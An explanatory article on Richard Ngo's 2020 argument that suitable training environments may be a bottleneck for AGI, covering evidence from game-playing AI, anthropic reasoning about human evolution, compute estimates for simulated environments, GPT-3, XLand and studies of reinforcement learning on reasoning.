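# Richard Ngo's argument that training environments may be a bottleneck for artificial general intelligence

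## Ngo's claim that few training tasks lead to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, including ones unlike anything in its training. People who forecast its arrival mostly look at the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, posted on 17 July 2020 to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Richard Ngo argued that what a system learns from matters more than it first appears. Ngo suggested that only a few kinds of training task may lead a learning system to general intelligence. If so, developers with ample computing power and good algorithms could still be held up by a lack of suitable training tasks.

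Ngo was then a research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and worked there from October 2018 to September 2020 according to the staff directory The Org. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted in a 2022 interview with Ngo that the job was on DeepMind's AGI safety team. Ngo next spent a year on a PhD comparing the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence, an interest already evident in the post.

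Ngo called the claim plausible but was "still very uncertain" about which environments would work, and concluded only that people should expect AGI to take longer than they otherwise would. In reply to a critic, Ngo added that the post was mainly about the coming decades, and that the case for environments already being the bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker.

Ngo makes three claims in the post, each stronger than the last: training on narrow tasks produces narrow systems, tasks that produce general ability are rare, and the work of finding or building such tasks will slow progress. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, and much of Ngo's evidence bears most directly on the first.

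### Training as a walk downhill

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its training environment is whatever it learns from, and Ngo uses the term broadly to include datasets, games, simulations and collections of scored tasks. Developers measure how badly the model does in that environment with a single number, called the error or loss, and reduce it by gradient descent. A computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates these effects from a small random batch of examples at each step.

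AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a clean case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on games against itself by descending this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the gap between the game's actual result, z, and the result the network predicted, v. The second grows when the network's move probabilities, p, differ from the probabilities, π, that a search through possible continuations recommended. The third penalises large parameters. These three terms contain everything the training rewards, and the first two concern only the game being played.

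The loss landscape is like a map where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the error. Gradient descent moves downhill on this landscape. It may stop in a local minimum, a hollow where every small step leads up even though there is lower ground elsewhere.

Ngo asks how much general systems outperform narrow ones in a given environment, and how easily training can reach them. The second question depends on whether gradients usually point towards general systems and how deep the local minima are along the way. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that there are many environments in which general systems do dramatically better and ordinary training can reach them. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that environments that straightforwardly reward the development of general intelligence are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks. Most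 models would then get stuck with specialised skills unless the environment had some special feature to prevent it.

An invented example shows how the answers to Ngo's two questions can come apart. Suppose a model must learn addition from a large, fixed set of sums, and has just two parameters, each running from 0 to 1. The parameter u is how far the model relies on a table of memorised answers, and v is how much of the ordinary carrying procedure it has built. Let its error be

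E = 10 − 9u − 2v − 8v² + 14uv

With u and v both at 0, the error is 10. A complete table with no procedure gives an error of 1, because a few of the sums don't fit in the table. The complete procedure alone gives an error of 0, and would also work on sums outside the set. The last term stands for interference, where a half-built procedure spoils answers the table had right.

At the start, raising u a little cuts the error four and a half times as fast as raising v by the same amount, since most of the benefit of carrying comes only when the procedure is nearly finished. Gradient descent therefore mostly builds the table. By the time u reaches about 0.16, interference outweighs the benefit of extending v, and training pushes v back down to zero. The model comes to rest at u = 1, v = 0, with an error of 1. Any small change from there makes things worse, and even the lowest route to the perfect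 solution climbs to an error of about 5.4 on the way. The general method is the best one in this environment, and training never finds it. (The numbers are made up and are no evidence about real networks.)

### Ordinary optimisers and weak inductive bias

Ngo's argument assumes that developers will keep using optimisers similar to stochastic gradient descent. A perfect optimiser would go straight to the lowest point of the loss landscape, however hilly it was, and the only remaining question would be how much general systems outperform narrow ones.

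Ngo's claim also assumes that the model has a weak inductive bias. A model's inductive bias is the tendency its design gives it, before it sees any data, to learn some things rather than others. In the addition example, a developer could build the carrying procedure into the model. Ngo doubts that anyone will do the same for general intelligence. He takes his reason from Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model acts, its attempts are scored, and the behaviour that scored well becomes more likely.

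In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that building in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then stalls. He recommended building in only the methods that let a system discover things for itself.

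Ngo argues that if models are powerful, general-purpose learners with little built in, what they learn depends mainly on what they train on. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned this step in the discussion under *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. Since some architectures learn more than others from the same data, Byrnes asked why a future architecture could not reach general intelligence in an environment where current ones fail. Ngo granted that future models might reason where current ones could not, by being more powerful across the board, but rejected the idea that researchers would design an architecture specifically biased towards reasoning. The disagreement matters because, if Byrnes is right about what a better algorithm could do, an environment that is poor for today's models might be good for their successors, and the rarity of easy paths to general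 intelligence would be due more to the algorithms of 2020 than to the environments.

Sutton's lesson also supports Ngo less than it may seem to. Sutton wrote about knowledge that researchers build into agents, and did not discuss the design of training environments. An environment carefully engineered to teach general reasoning could be another way of building in human ideas, and could work less well than cruder environments with more data.

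### The argument from chess, Go and StarCraft

Ngo's main evidence is that AI researchers have repeatedly taken on tasks that seemed to require general intelligence and found that they did not. Ngo gives chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft as examples, and also mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Chess is the best documented case. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, means-ends analysis and several varieties of learning. Researchers assumed that a program would need those abilities to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011)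 likewise reports that progress in chess did not yield the techniques for real-world problems that people had expected. Chollet argues that researchers were wrong to assume that machines would learn chess the way people do. A person must use general abilities to learn to play well, but a machine can take shortcuts, and "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

AlphaZero is a closer parallel to Ngo's worry than Deep Blue, because it learned to play rather than following rules its programmers had written by hand. It overtook the strongest chess program after four hours of training and the strongest shogi program in under two. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate copy for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that the network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Some of that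 narrowness is trivial, since the designers shaped each network's inputs and outputs by hand for one game's board and moves. A chess network's failure at Go is therefore weak evidence about whether it learned anything general.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is better evidence because it was narrow even within that game. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. But Chollet notes that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and that within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Ngo told 80,000 Hours that systems like this, and the ones that play StarCraft, may not be planning in any meaningful sense. With that much data, they could have learned rules of thumb instead.

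This record shows that even superhuman skill in these games does not require general intelligence. It does not settle which of Ngo's two questions has the unfavourable answer, because nobody had a general system to compare with the narrow ones. Perhaps a general system would play chess no better than a narrow one, or perhaps it would play better but training cannot produce it.

The record supports the claim that suitable environments are rare only by induction from a handful of cases, all of them games. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with the right action for each and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Such a program could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data, as they can for games. So the record may be better evidence about closed worlds with endless, easily generated data than about environments in general.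 Ngo responds by challenging anyone who thinks they have found tasks that will produce general intelligence to ask how their position differs from that of earlier researchers who believed the same about theirs.

### Nothing rewards success on tasks outside the training set

Ngo also argues from how training works. Training always computes error on a particular task, but an AGI would have to cope with very different tasks. Developers have no principled way to reward a model for solving a training task in a way that will carry over to those other tasks. Machine learning has always faced a small version of this problem, which is getting a model to do well on new examples of the task it trained on. Ngo thinks the version that matters for AGI is much broader.

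Ngo expects developers to respond by training on more tasks, but argues that they will never come close to covering everything an AGI should be able to do. That is surely true, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because a model that learned carrying from ten thousand sums does not need training on the rest. The strength of the objection depends on whether, past some degree of variety, training finds one general method more easily than many separate tricks. Ngo gives no estimate of where that point lies or whether it exists.

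The other remedy is regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as the penalty on large parameters in AlphaZero's loss. Ngo expects regularisation to be very helpful overall, but thinks little is understood about whether it could turn a hard path into an easy one.

Experiments on image recognition support that caution. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of training pictures with random ones, so that networks could fit them only by memorising. Standard networks memorised all the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. On a harder set, with over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network still memorised about 95% of the random labels, and about 90% with regularisation switched on. Ngo also notes in the post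 that large networks can simply memorise, even when the feedback is random.

But in the same experiments, one of these networks, trained on the true labels of the smaller set, classified about 86% of new pictures correctly with no regularisation, and 89% with two common forms of it. It generalised even though it had ample capacity to memorise the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new examples. Six years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise as well as they do. These findings give little reason to be more or less confident in Ngo's claim than his post expressed. If researchers cannot explain why a network recognises a new photograph of a cat, they cannot say whether networks will also generalise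 from one kind of task to another.

The argument from unseen tasks therefore shows only that training is not guaranteed to reward general ability, which could still appear as a by-product. Ngo's own example of broad generalisation, humans' ability to do mathematics despite never having evolved for it, is clearly such a by-product. He argues separately, however, that the human case is weak evidence about how often this happens.

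### Features that might make a path easier

Ngo briefly explained the idea behind this claim in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview. He said that a system can memorise heuristics in a narrow domain, but that long time horizons, a wide range of environments or scarce data call for something that gets "more out of less".

The 2020 post lists three candidate features: competition among many agents, realistic simulation, and certain kinds of human feedback. Ngo thought some of them would be hard to supply. If flexible tool use matters, a simulation would need objects that an agent can handle in open-ended ways, and even the best video games were far from that. A model meant to produce new scientific theories might need thousands or millions of example theories, or it might only repeat existing ones. For human feedback, Ngo suggested in the discussion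 that people could annotate a large body of text to mark which passages reason well. Ngo thought the search for the right features could cause delay, because researchers did not know which ones would make a big difference and might take a long time to find out.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had already shown in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) that competition can create new training tasks. They had two small teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them; seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders responded by dragging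 the ramps away and locking them in place. After 380 million games in all, the seekers discovered that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders learned to lock down every box first. Each time one side improved, the other faced a new task that the researchers hadn't had to write, a process called an autocurriculum.

The details of the environment mattered a good deal. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared. They also thought the game would probably produce no further stages without changes. The skills agents learned had limited benefits for other tasks. On five new tasks in the same simulated world, agents with hide-and-seek experience did somewhat better than the alternatives on three. On a fourth, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting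 from scratch.

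## What human evolution can and cannot show, 2020 to 2022

Ngo argued in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that the existence of humans can't show how much luck their intelligence took. He was defending the hard paths hypothesis, which holds that environments suitable for developing general intelligence are rare. Humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment for it, which seems to count against the hypothesis, because engineers who are trying should be able to achieve what evolution did blindly. Ngo suspected that many people dismiss the hypothesis for this reason. He replied that the human case suffers from an observation selection effect. As long as some environments in the universe lead to general intelligence, anyone able to ask the question comes from one of them, regardless of how many planets have life that developed only narrow skills.

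### Three ways to count the same observation

To use invented numbers, suppose the universe has 10¹² planets suitable for life, and someone initially thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the easy hypothesis, general intelligence arises on half of these planets. Under the hard one, it arises on one in a million.

A naive calculation treats Earth as a planet drawn at random. Such a planet produces general intelligence with probability 0.5 if doing so is easy and 0.000001 if it is hard, so the existence of humans favours the easy hypothesis by 500,000 to 1.

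Ngo objects that nobody drew Earth at random. If the evidence is only that observers exist somewhere, the odds between the easy and hard hypotheses stay even. About 500 billion planets would have observers under the easy hypothesis and about a million under the hard one, so at least one such planet is practically certain under both.

But one can also weight each hypothesis by how many observers it predicts. If every successful planet has about the same number of observers, the easy hypothesis predicts 500,000 times as many as the hard one, and this weighting restores the original odds.

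The last two calculations follow from rival principles about observer selection. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined what each implies for arguments from evolution to AI. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however rarely this happens, so the finding is not evidence of how often it happens. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers.

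Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Before checking the room number, a follower of SSA gives heads and tails even odds, while a follower of SIA favours tails by 100 to 1. Suppose the number is ten or lower. Everyone has such a number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails. The follower of SSA now favours heads by 100 to 1, and the follower of SIA is back at even odds.

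Shulman and Bostrom thought some readers would object to the self-indication assumption (SIA) because it draws strong conclusions about the world from almost no observation. In their hard scenario, intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. A follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this scenario is false, even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy scenario. Under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must also become certain that they live in one.

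Ngo's reply therefore works under SSA and fails under SIA, and the post contains no argument for either. The reply also works only if the universe is large. With only a thousand suitable planets, the hard hypothesis would make it 99.9% likely that there were no observers anywhere, so the existence of observers would favour the easy hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1.

SIA supports Ngo's critics less than those odds suggest, though, because the odds are for whole planets and his hypothesis is about environments. On Earth, evolution has acted on millions of species in different environments. If evolution gets ten million independent tries at general intelligence on each planet and succeeds on half of all planets, each try has only about a one in 14 million chance. General intelligence would then be common among planets even though environments that lead to it were rare.

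### Evidence from other animals and from timing

Under SSA, some facts about evolution are still informative. The selection effect guarantees that every step towards human intelligence happened once, in humanity's own line of descent, but not that any step happened twice. Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked at abilities that evolved independently in distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food stores.

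It was probably not very hard for evolution to get from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities. In a set of slides, Shulman listed three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between animals like these and humans, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Only the first reading counts against Ngo's argument, and the evidence from these animals doesn't show which is right. Shulman and Bostrom make the comparison with chess programs, saying that an octopus's brain could be a dead end in the same way.

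The timing of human evolution is a second kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution may have needed a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than Earth's entire habitable period. If these steps happen at random and in sequence, the chance of completing n of them within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, then among planets where all seven happen within the habitable period, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, would complete them this early. With hundreds of steps, almost none would. The same model implies that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

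One hard step would be enough for Ngo's argument, if it was the step from narrow to general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also note that the model can't detect a quick dead end that blocks later progress. Suppose the first nervous system to evolve usually takes over every niche, and most first designs can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where it did evolve, the timing would look the same as if it were common. This resembles the local minima that Ngo fears in AI training.

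Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenged Carter's model in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface was uninhabitable for them, and for some of their necessary forerunners, until conditions changed. Each advance then came fairly quickly once its conditions were in place. The economist Robin Hanson, who had developed Carter's model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each advance might have waited for something such as more oxygen, but that the new account does not explain why the gaps between the major advances are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left.

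This dispute changes little for Ngo's argument. If Mills and colleagues are right, there is less reason to think that human intelligence took extraordinary luck. But their account also makes human intelligence depend on the right environment, which took billions of years to appear on Earth. Some of the conditions life needed, such as oxygen, are irrelevant to a computer. Hanson also lists a kind of step in which life enters a state permanently, and that state may be the wrong one. Such dead ends could exist even if slow, improbable searches were unnecessary.

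### Elephants and enlarged brains

Ngo accepted that the human case would be strong evidence for easy paths to general intelligence if people studied their ancestors' environment closely and found nothing special about it. He thought they would find many special features, and gave a list he called incomplete: large social groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection and the possibility of infidelity, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching and of noticing when others break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If general intelligence needed all of these together, an environment that produces it would be difficult to design.

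That assumption is very uncertain, because the list shows which conditions were present but not that any of them was necessary. A similar list could be made for almost any outcome in history. The list does establish that nobody can yet rule out that such conditions are necessary, which is all Ngo needs to answer people who treat the human case as decisive.

To explore which conditions mattered, Ngo imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as a human has, without increasing its brain's size, weight or energy use. The species would then evolve for a hundred million years or so, away from humans, with changes only to the structure and contents of its brain and none to its body. Ngo expected almost any species to gain new narrow skills, but thought most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many might be too solitary for communication to matter much, or have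 bodies unsuited to complex tools. Others might soon get so good at exploiting the animals around them that more intelligence would bring little benefit.

The thought experiment removes the physical burden of a large brain, so anything that still limits a species must come from its body and surroundings. Ngo only expects this result, however, and holding bodies fixed makes failure more likely, because over a hundred million years a species with a powerful brain and clumsy paws might well evolve better paws.

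A commenter took the argument to be that elephants had failed to evolve human-like intelligence despite being long-lived social mammals with huge brains and the ability to handle objects, in an environment not so different from the human one. Ngo replied that his claim was that elephants *wouldn't* evolve such intelligence, and that the fact that they *didn't* is weak evidence for this. If elephants had evolved it first, they would now be asking why primates hadn't. Shulman and Bostrom had made the related point that the first species to develop technology tends to take over the niche and drive rivals extinct, as humans did with all other hominids. An intelligent species could therefore find itself alone even if intelligence evolves easily.

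Ngo also conceded that the thought experiment, which nobody can run, is still subject to the selection effect. Chimpanzees share most of our history, so they also had most of whatever luck humans had. Even distant species may share some of it. Sexual selection is ancient, and Ngo speculated that the limited storage capacity of DNA might stop brains from settling into narrow solutions, much as regularisation is meant to do in machine learning. Training environments for AI would not have these features by default. So if many species with enlarged brains reached general intelligence, that would be only modest evidence that AI training will produce it. If most failed despite sharing some of our luck, Ngo's case would be stronger.

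### What designers can skip

Unlike evolution, AI developers are trying to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect developers to be more efficient. Much of natural selection was for other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Bigger brains use more energy and slow down maturation, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. A developer can remove those disadvantages and also set a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests of intelligence.

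Ngo doubted the last of these, given the record of chess and Go. But he accepted a more specific version of the point, which Byrnes made in the comments. Byrnes argued that evolving language is a chicken-and-egg problem, because the ability to express rich concepts is useless until others can understand them, and vice versa. The abilities that a technological society demands have the same problem, since there may be little pressure to evolve them before such a society exists. Byrnes suspected that this was why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. An AI doesn't face the problem with language, because people have already produced the language.

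Ngo agreed and edited the post to acknowledge that an AI trained on gigabytes of text doesn't have to derive language from scratch. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of two great bottlenecks in the history of life, alongside the genetic code. If that is right, Ngo conceded a lot with this small edit, because AI developers start with the solution to one of evolution's hardest problems.

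No such ready-made record exists for flexible tool use or scientific theorising, which Ngo gave as examples of abilities that might stay hard. A model can read descriptions of what hands do but can't practise those actions through text, and there are few major scientific theories to learn from. Ngo thought that supplying enough example theories might be feasible but would make development significantly slower than if training on the whole internet were enough.

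### The hypothesis in a 2021 forecasting model

In September 2021, a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk built the hard paths hypothesis into a model of when AI might be able to do almost all the economically relevant information work that people do. The model considers several routes to such AI and uses the earliest date on which any of them succeeds. The hypothesis affects two of them, simulated evolution and ordinary deep learning with further improvements. Each of these succeeds on the first date when developers have both enough hardware and a suitable environment or dataset.

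The two requirements can't substitute for each other. If hardware is sufficient in 2035 but suitable data isn't available until 2050, the route becomes feasible in 2050, even if chips get cheaper before then. The project used the same structure to represent the views of people who think deep learning can't reach this level. Some of them may believe current methods would work with the right data, but nobody will assemble it.

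In the model, a hard step somewhere between the first neurons and humans makes the hypothesis more likely. So does a need for embodiment, meaning that a system must act through a real or simulated body to understand the world, because this would rule out most of the environments that need little compute. The hypothesis becomes less likely if small improvements in intelligence are easy to make around the human level. According to the project, the brain itself would be especially informative about this. If the human brain is basically a scaled-up primate brain, then having more neurons explains much of human intelligence, and Ngo's animals with enlarged brains might do better than he expected.

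The model also separates two kinds of luck that are often conflated in the evolutionary argument. If Earth's environment was unusual, suitable environments would be harder to find, but rerunning evolution in the right one wouldn't take more computation. If the environment was ordinary and evolution happened to find a rare design, developers would have to repeat the search many times, so the model's estimate of the computation they need is higher. Only the first kind of luck supports Ngo's claim about environments. The second is a reason to expect AGI later, but the bottleneck would be computing power.

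### The cost of running an environment

Even a developer who knew exactly which environment to build would need computation to run it. Ajeya Cotra assumed in her 2020 report on AI timelines that this would be minor compared with the computation needed to run the model during training. That is plainly true for text, images and video. Cotra was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but thought it was likely true for them too. She noted that game-playing agents used about as much computation as the games themselves, and that larger agents could still improve on the same games.

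The assumption matters most for one of Cotra's estimates, which uses the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons as a rough guide to what training might need. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ operations a second to get 10⁴¹ operations, and gave this estimate 10% of the weight in the final forecast. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that it counts only the neurons, when a simulation must also compute the world they respond to. Sempere didn't know how detailed that world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs perhaps 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, which is negligible next to 10²⁵, but a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere could need vastly more than any supercomputer can supply.

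One reply under Sempere's post tried to estimate how detailed a simulated environment could be. If the brains take 10²⁵ operations a second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would hardly change the total. Divided over Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that gives each square metre about 8 × 10⁹ operations a second. A plot ten metres by ten gets nearly 10¹², about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought that was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation.

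The answer changes if the simulation has to allocate detail by animal instead of by area of land. Cotra counts about 10²¹ nematode worms and similar tiny creatures alive at any time, which leaves each with only a few thousand operations a second. Giving every worm the equivalent of a graphics card would raise the computation required about ten-million-fold. The commenter doubted that worms mattered so much. Sempere replied that the plots can't run separately because objects and animals cross between them, and that saving computation on empty areas makes it harder to keep the world consistent. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, a later project meant to extend Sempere's criticism, found it hard to make progress on how much computation the environment would need and turned to other criticisms of the estimate.

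The arithmetic is inconclusive because the compute required depends on what the simulation can leave out. Shulman and Bostrom had suggested that the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably look very different from nature, with abstract problems in place of landscapes and predators. Such an environment could need very little compute. But a developer can leave out details such as worms and weather only after finding out that they don't matter, and Ngo argued that nobody knew which features mattered.

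## What training on text showed, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 about seven weeks before Ngo's post, and it was the first hard case for the claim that narrow tasks produce narrow systems. OpenAI had trained it on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, or token, in a very large corpus. Developers now call this stage pretraining. For a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the error is

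L = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is how surprising each token was, on average, given all the tokens before it. The formula has no terms for arithmetic, translation or reasoning.

The text used to train language models includes arithmetic and translation, so a model that can add will better predict what follows "417 + 385 =", and one that knows some French will better predict a page that gives a sentence in both English and French. Playing chess only requires finding good moves, but predicting the next word of a web page may require almost anything people know. GPT-3 picked up many abilities that nobody had trained it for. Ngo told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that people could make up a new task, put a couple of examples in the prompt, and often see GPT-3 perform it.

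### The exchange over GPT-3

Nobody in the discussion under *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* considered GPT-3 an AGI, but they disagreed about what it was missing. Byrnes thought it had the right environment but the wrong architecture. Byrnes argued that predicting human language had already given GPT-3 a wide range of humanlike concepts, but that reasoning needs an algorithm that constructs and tests explanations while it runs. Byrnes believed that transformers, the kind of network GPT-3 uses, don't do this at any size. In what Byrnes called a caricature of this view, someone would eventually invent an algorithm suited to reasoning, run it on the same text, and get AGI.

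Ngo accepted that GPT-3 had some humanlike concepts but was less sure that it could reason. He thought its fluency was the same type of evidence as the success of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, "although significantly weaker", because GPT-3 had arguably also become very good at its task without being able to reason. Ngo found it plausible that training on language alone would plateau before any successor to GPT-3 could reason.

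Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, mostly sided with Ngo. Shah doubted that a better architecture would make text prediction a route to AGI, unless developers built so much into the architecture that the text hardly mattered. But nobody yet knew that transformers trained on text couldn't reason, Shah added, and Shah wouldn't claim that further scaling would fail to produce reasoning. This uncertainty weakened Ngo's comparison of GPT-3 with Deep Blue. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess even though it was already the best player in the world, so improving its chess was unlikely to make it more general. GPT-3 was still far from the best possible predictor of text, and a better one might have needed to reason.

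Shah also wrote that the hard paths hypothesis was a central reason for expecting AGI later than others working on deep learning did. But GPT-3 showed quite a lot of generality, so Shah had begun to put more weight on the idea that designing the environment won't be too hard, and now expected AGI sooner than before. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the environment matters less than he had thought, but didn't say how much it had changed his view.

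His later remarks went further in the same direction, though not steadily. In September 2021, in a document reproduced in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he still started from the record of chess and similar challenges. In March 2022 he told AXRP that AGI would definitely need real reasoning but might not need a new architecture for it, because explicit reasoning may be a kind of pattern matching. If so, fluency without reasoning could be a step toward reasoning, and GPT-3 was a poor parallel to Deep Blue. Later that year he said he had been surprised by how sensible GPT-3's plans were when he asked it what an AI should do in some situation. He saw a clear difference between producing a plan and acting on it, but no obvious barrier between them.

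### DeepMind's bet on simulated worlds

DeepMind was pursuing a different route while Ngo worked there. In early 2026, Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu in the podcast episode *Dreamers and Doomers* that DeepMind had done notably little work on language. The company's leaders believed that intelligence required data from acting in a world, and even the language projects mostly used words to steer agents around simulators. Its multi-agent team wanted to extend the self-play that had worked for AlphaGo by giving agents more complex worlds to compete in. Two of the three candidate features in Ngo's 2020 post, competition among many agents and realistic simulation, belong to the same approach.

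In 2021 DeepMind tried this on a large scale with XLand, a system that generated millions of related games. Each game combined a three-dimensional world, a set of other players and a goal written as a logical formula built from simple statements. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is "I see my opponent" and the other's is "my opponent does not see me". Each agent received its goal and a first-person view of the world. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, using each generation to supply opponents for the next, and kept adjusting which games the agents played to suit their ability.

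The agents could play games they had never encountered, without further training. With a little extra training, they also learned some games at which agents trained from scratch failed completely. When an agent had to arrange coloured cubes in a particular way, it tried several arrangements until it reached one it rated highly. But agents that used ramps to climb often failed to use them to cross gaps, and they struggled with unfamiliar cooperative games that required following another player.

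Shah rejected the idea that these agents had learned general strategies for solving problems. Shah argued that a model copes with new values of a feature only if that feature varied in training. An agent trained only to go to yellow pyramids, for example, doesn't need to learn a procedure that works for blue ones. XLand varied its worlds and goals far more than the earlier hide-and-seek experiment, and its agents adapted better. But Shah predicted that they would fail in any world that didn't closely resemble XLand, and at the goal "move all the pyramids near each other", because the language used to specify goals couldn't express "all".

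XLand fits the hard paths hypothesis despite its millions of games. Its games varied only along the dimensions its designers had thought to vary. GPT-3's developers got much wider variety without designing it, because people had already written about so many things.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Ngo's guess that training on language alone would plateau is hard to check against the newest models, because developers no longer train them only to predict text. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, developers have followed pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and scores 1 if the answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Ngo's guess looks good if this stage supplies the ability to reason, but if it only draws out an ability the model already had, then predicting text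 was enough to teach it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1, this measures reliability, and with k in the hundreds, it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. For example, suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Its single-attempt average is 5.5%. In 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises A's success rate to 90% and lowers B's to zero, the single-attempt average rises to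 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions scored higher when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and passed them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. Results were similar for programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

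A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In a set of school word problems, there were 25 that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and it produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The original model also gave high probability to solutions the trained model wrote, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning let it solve problems it previously could not.

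This is good evidence that models of that generation had learned to reason, though unreliably, before any reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about newer models, because the models tested were small and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more.

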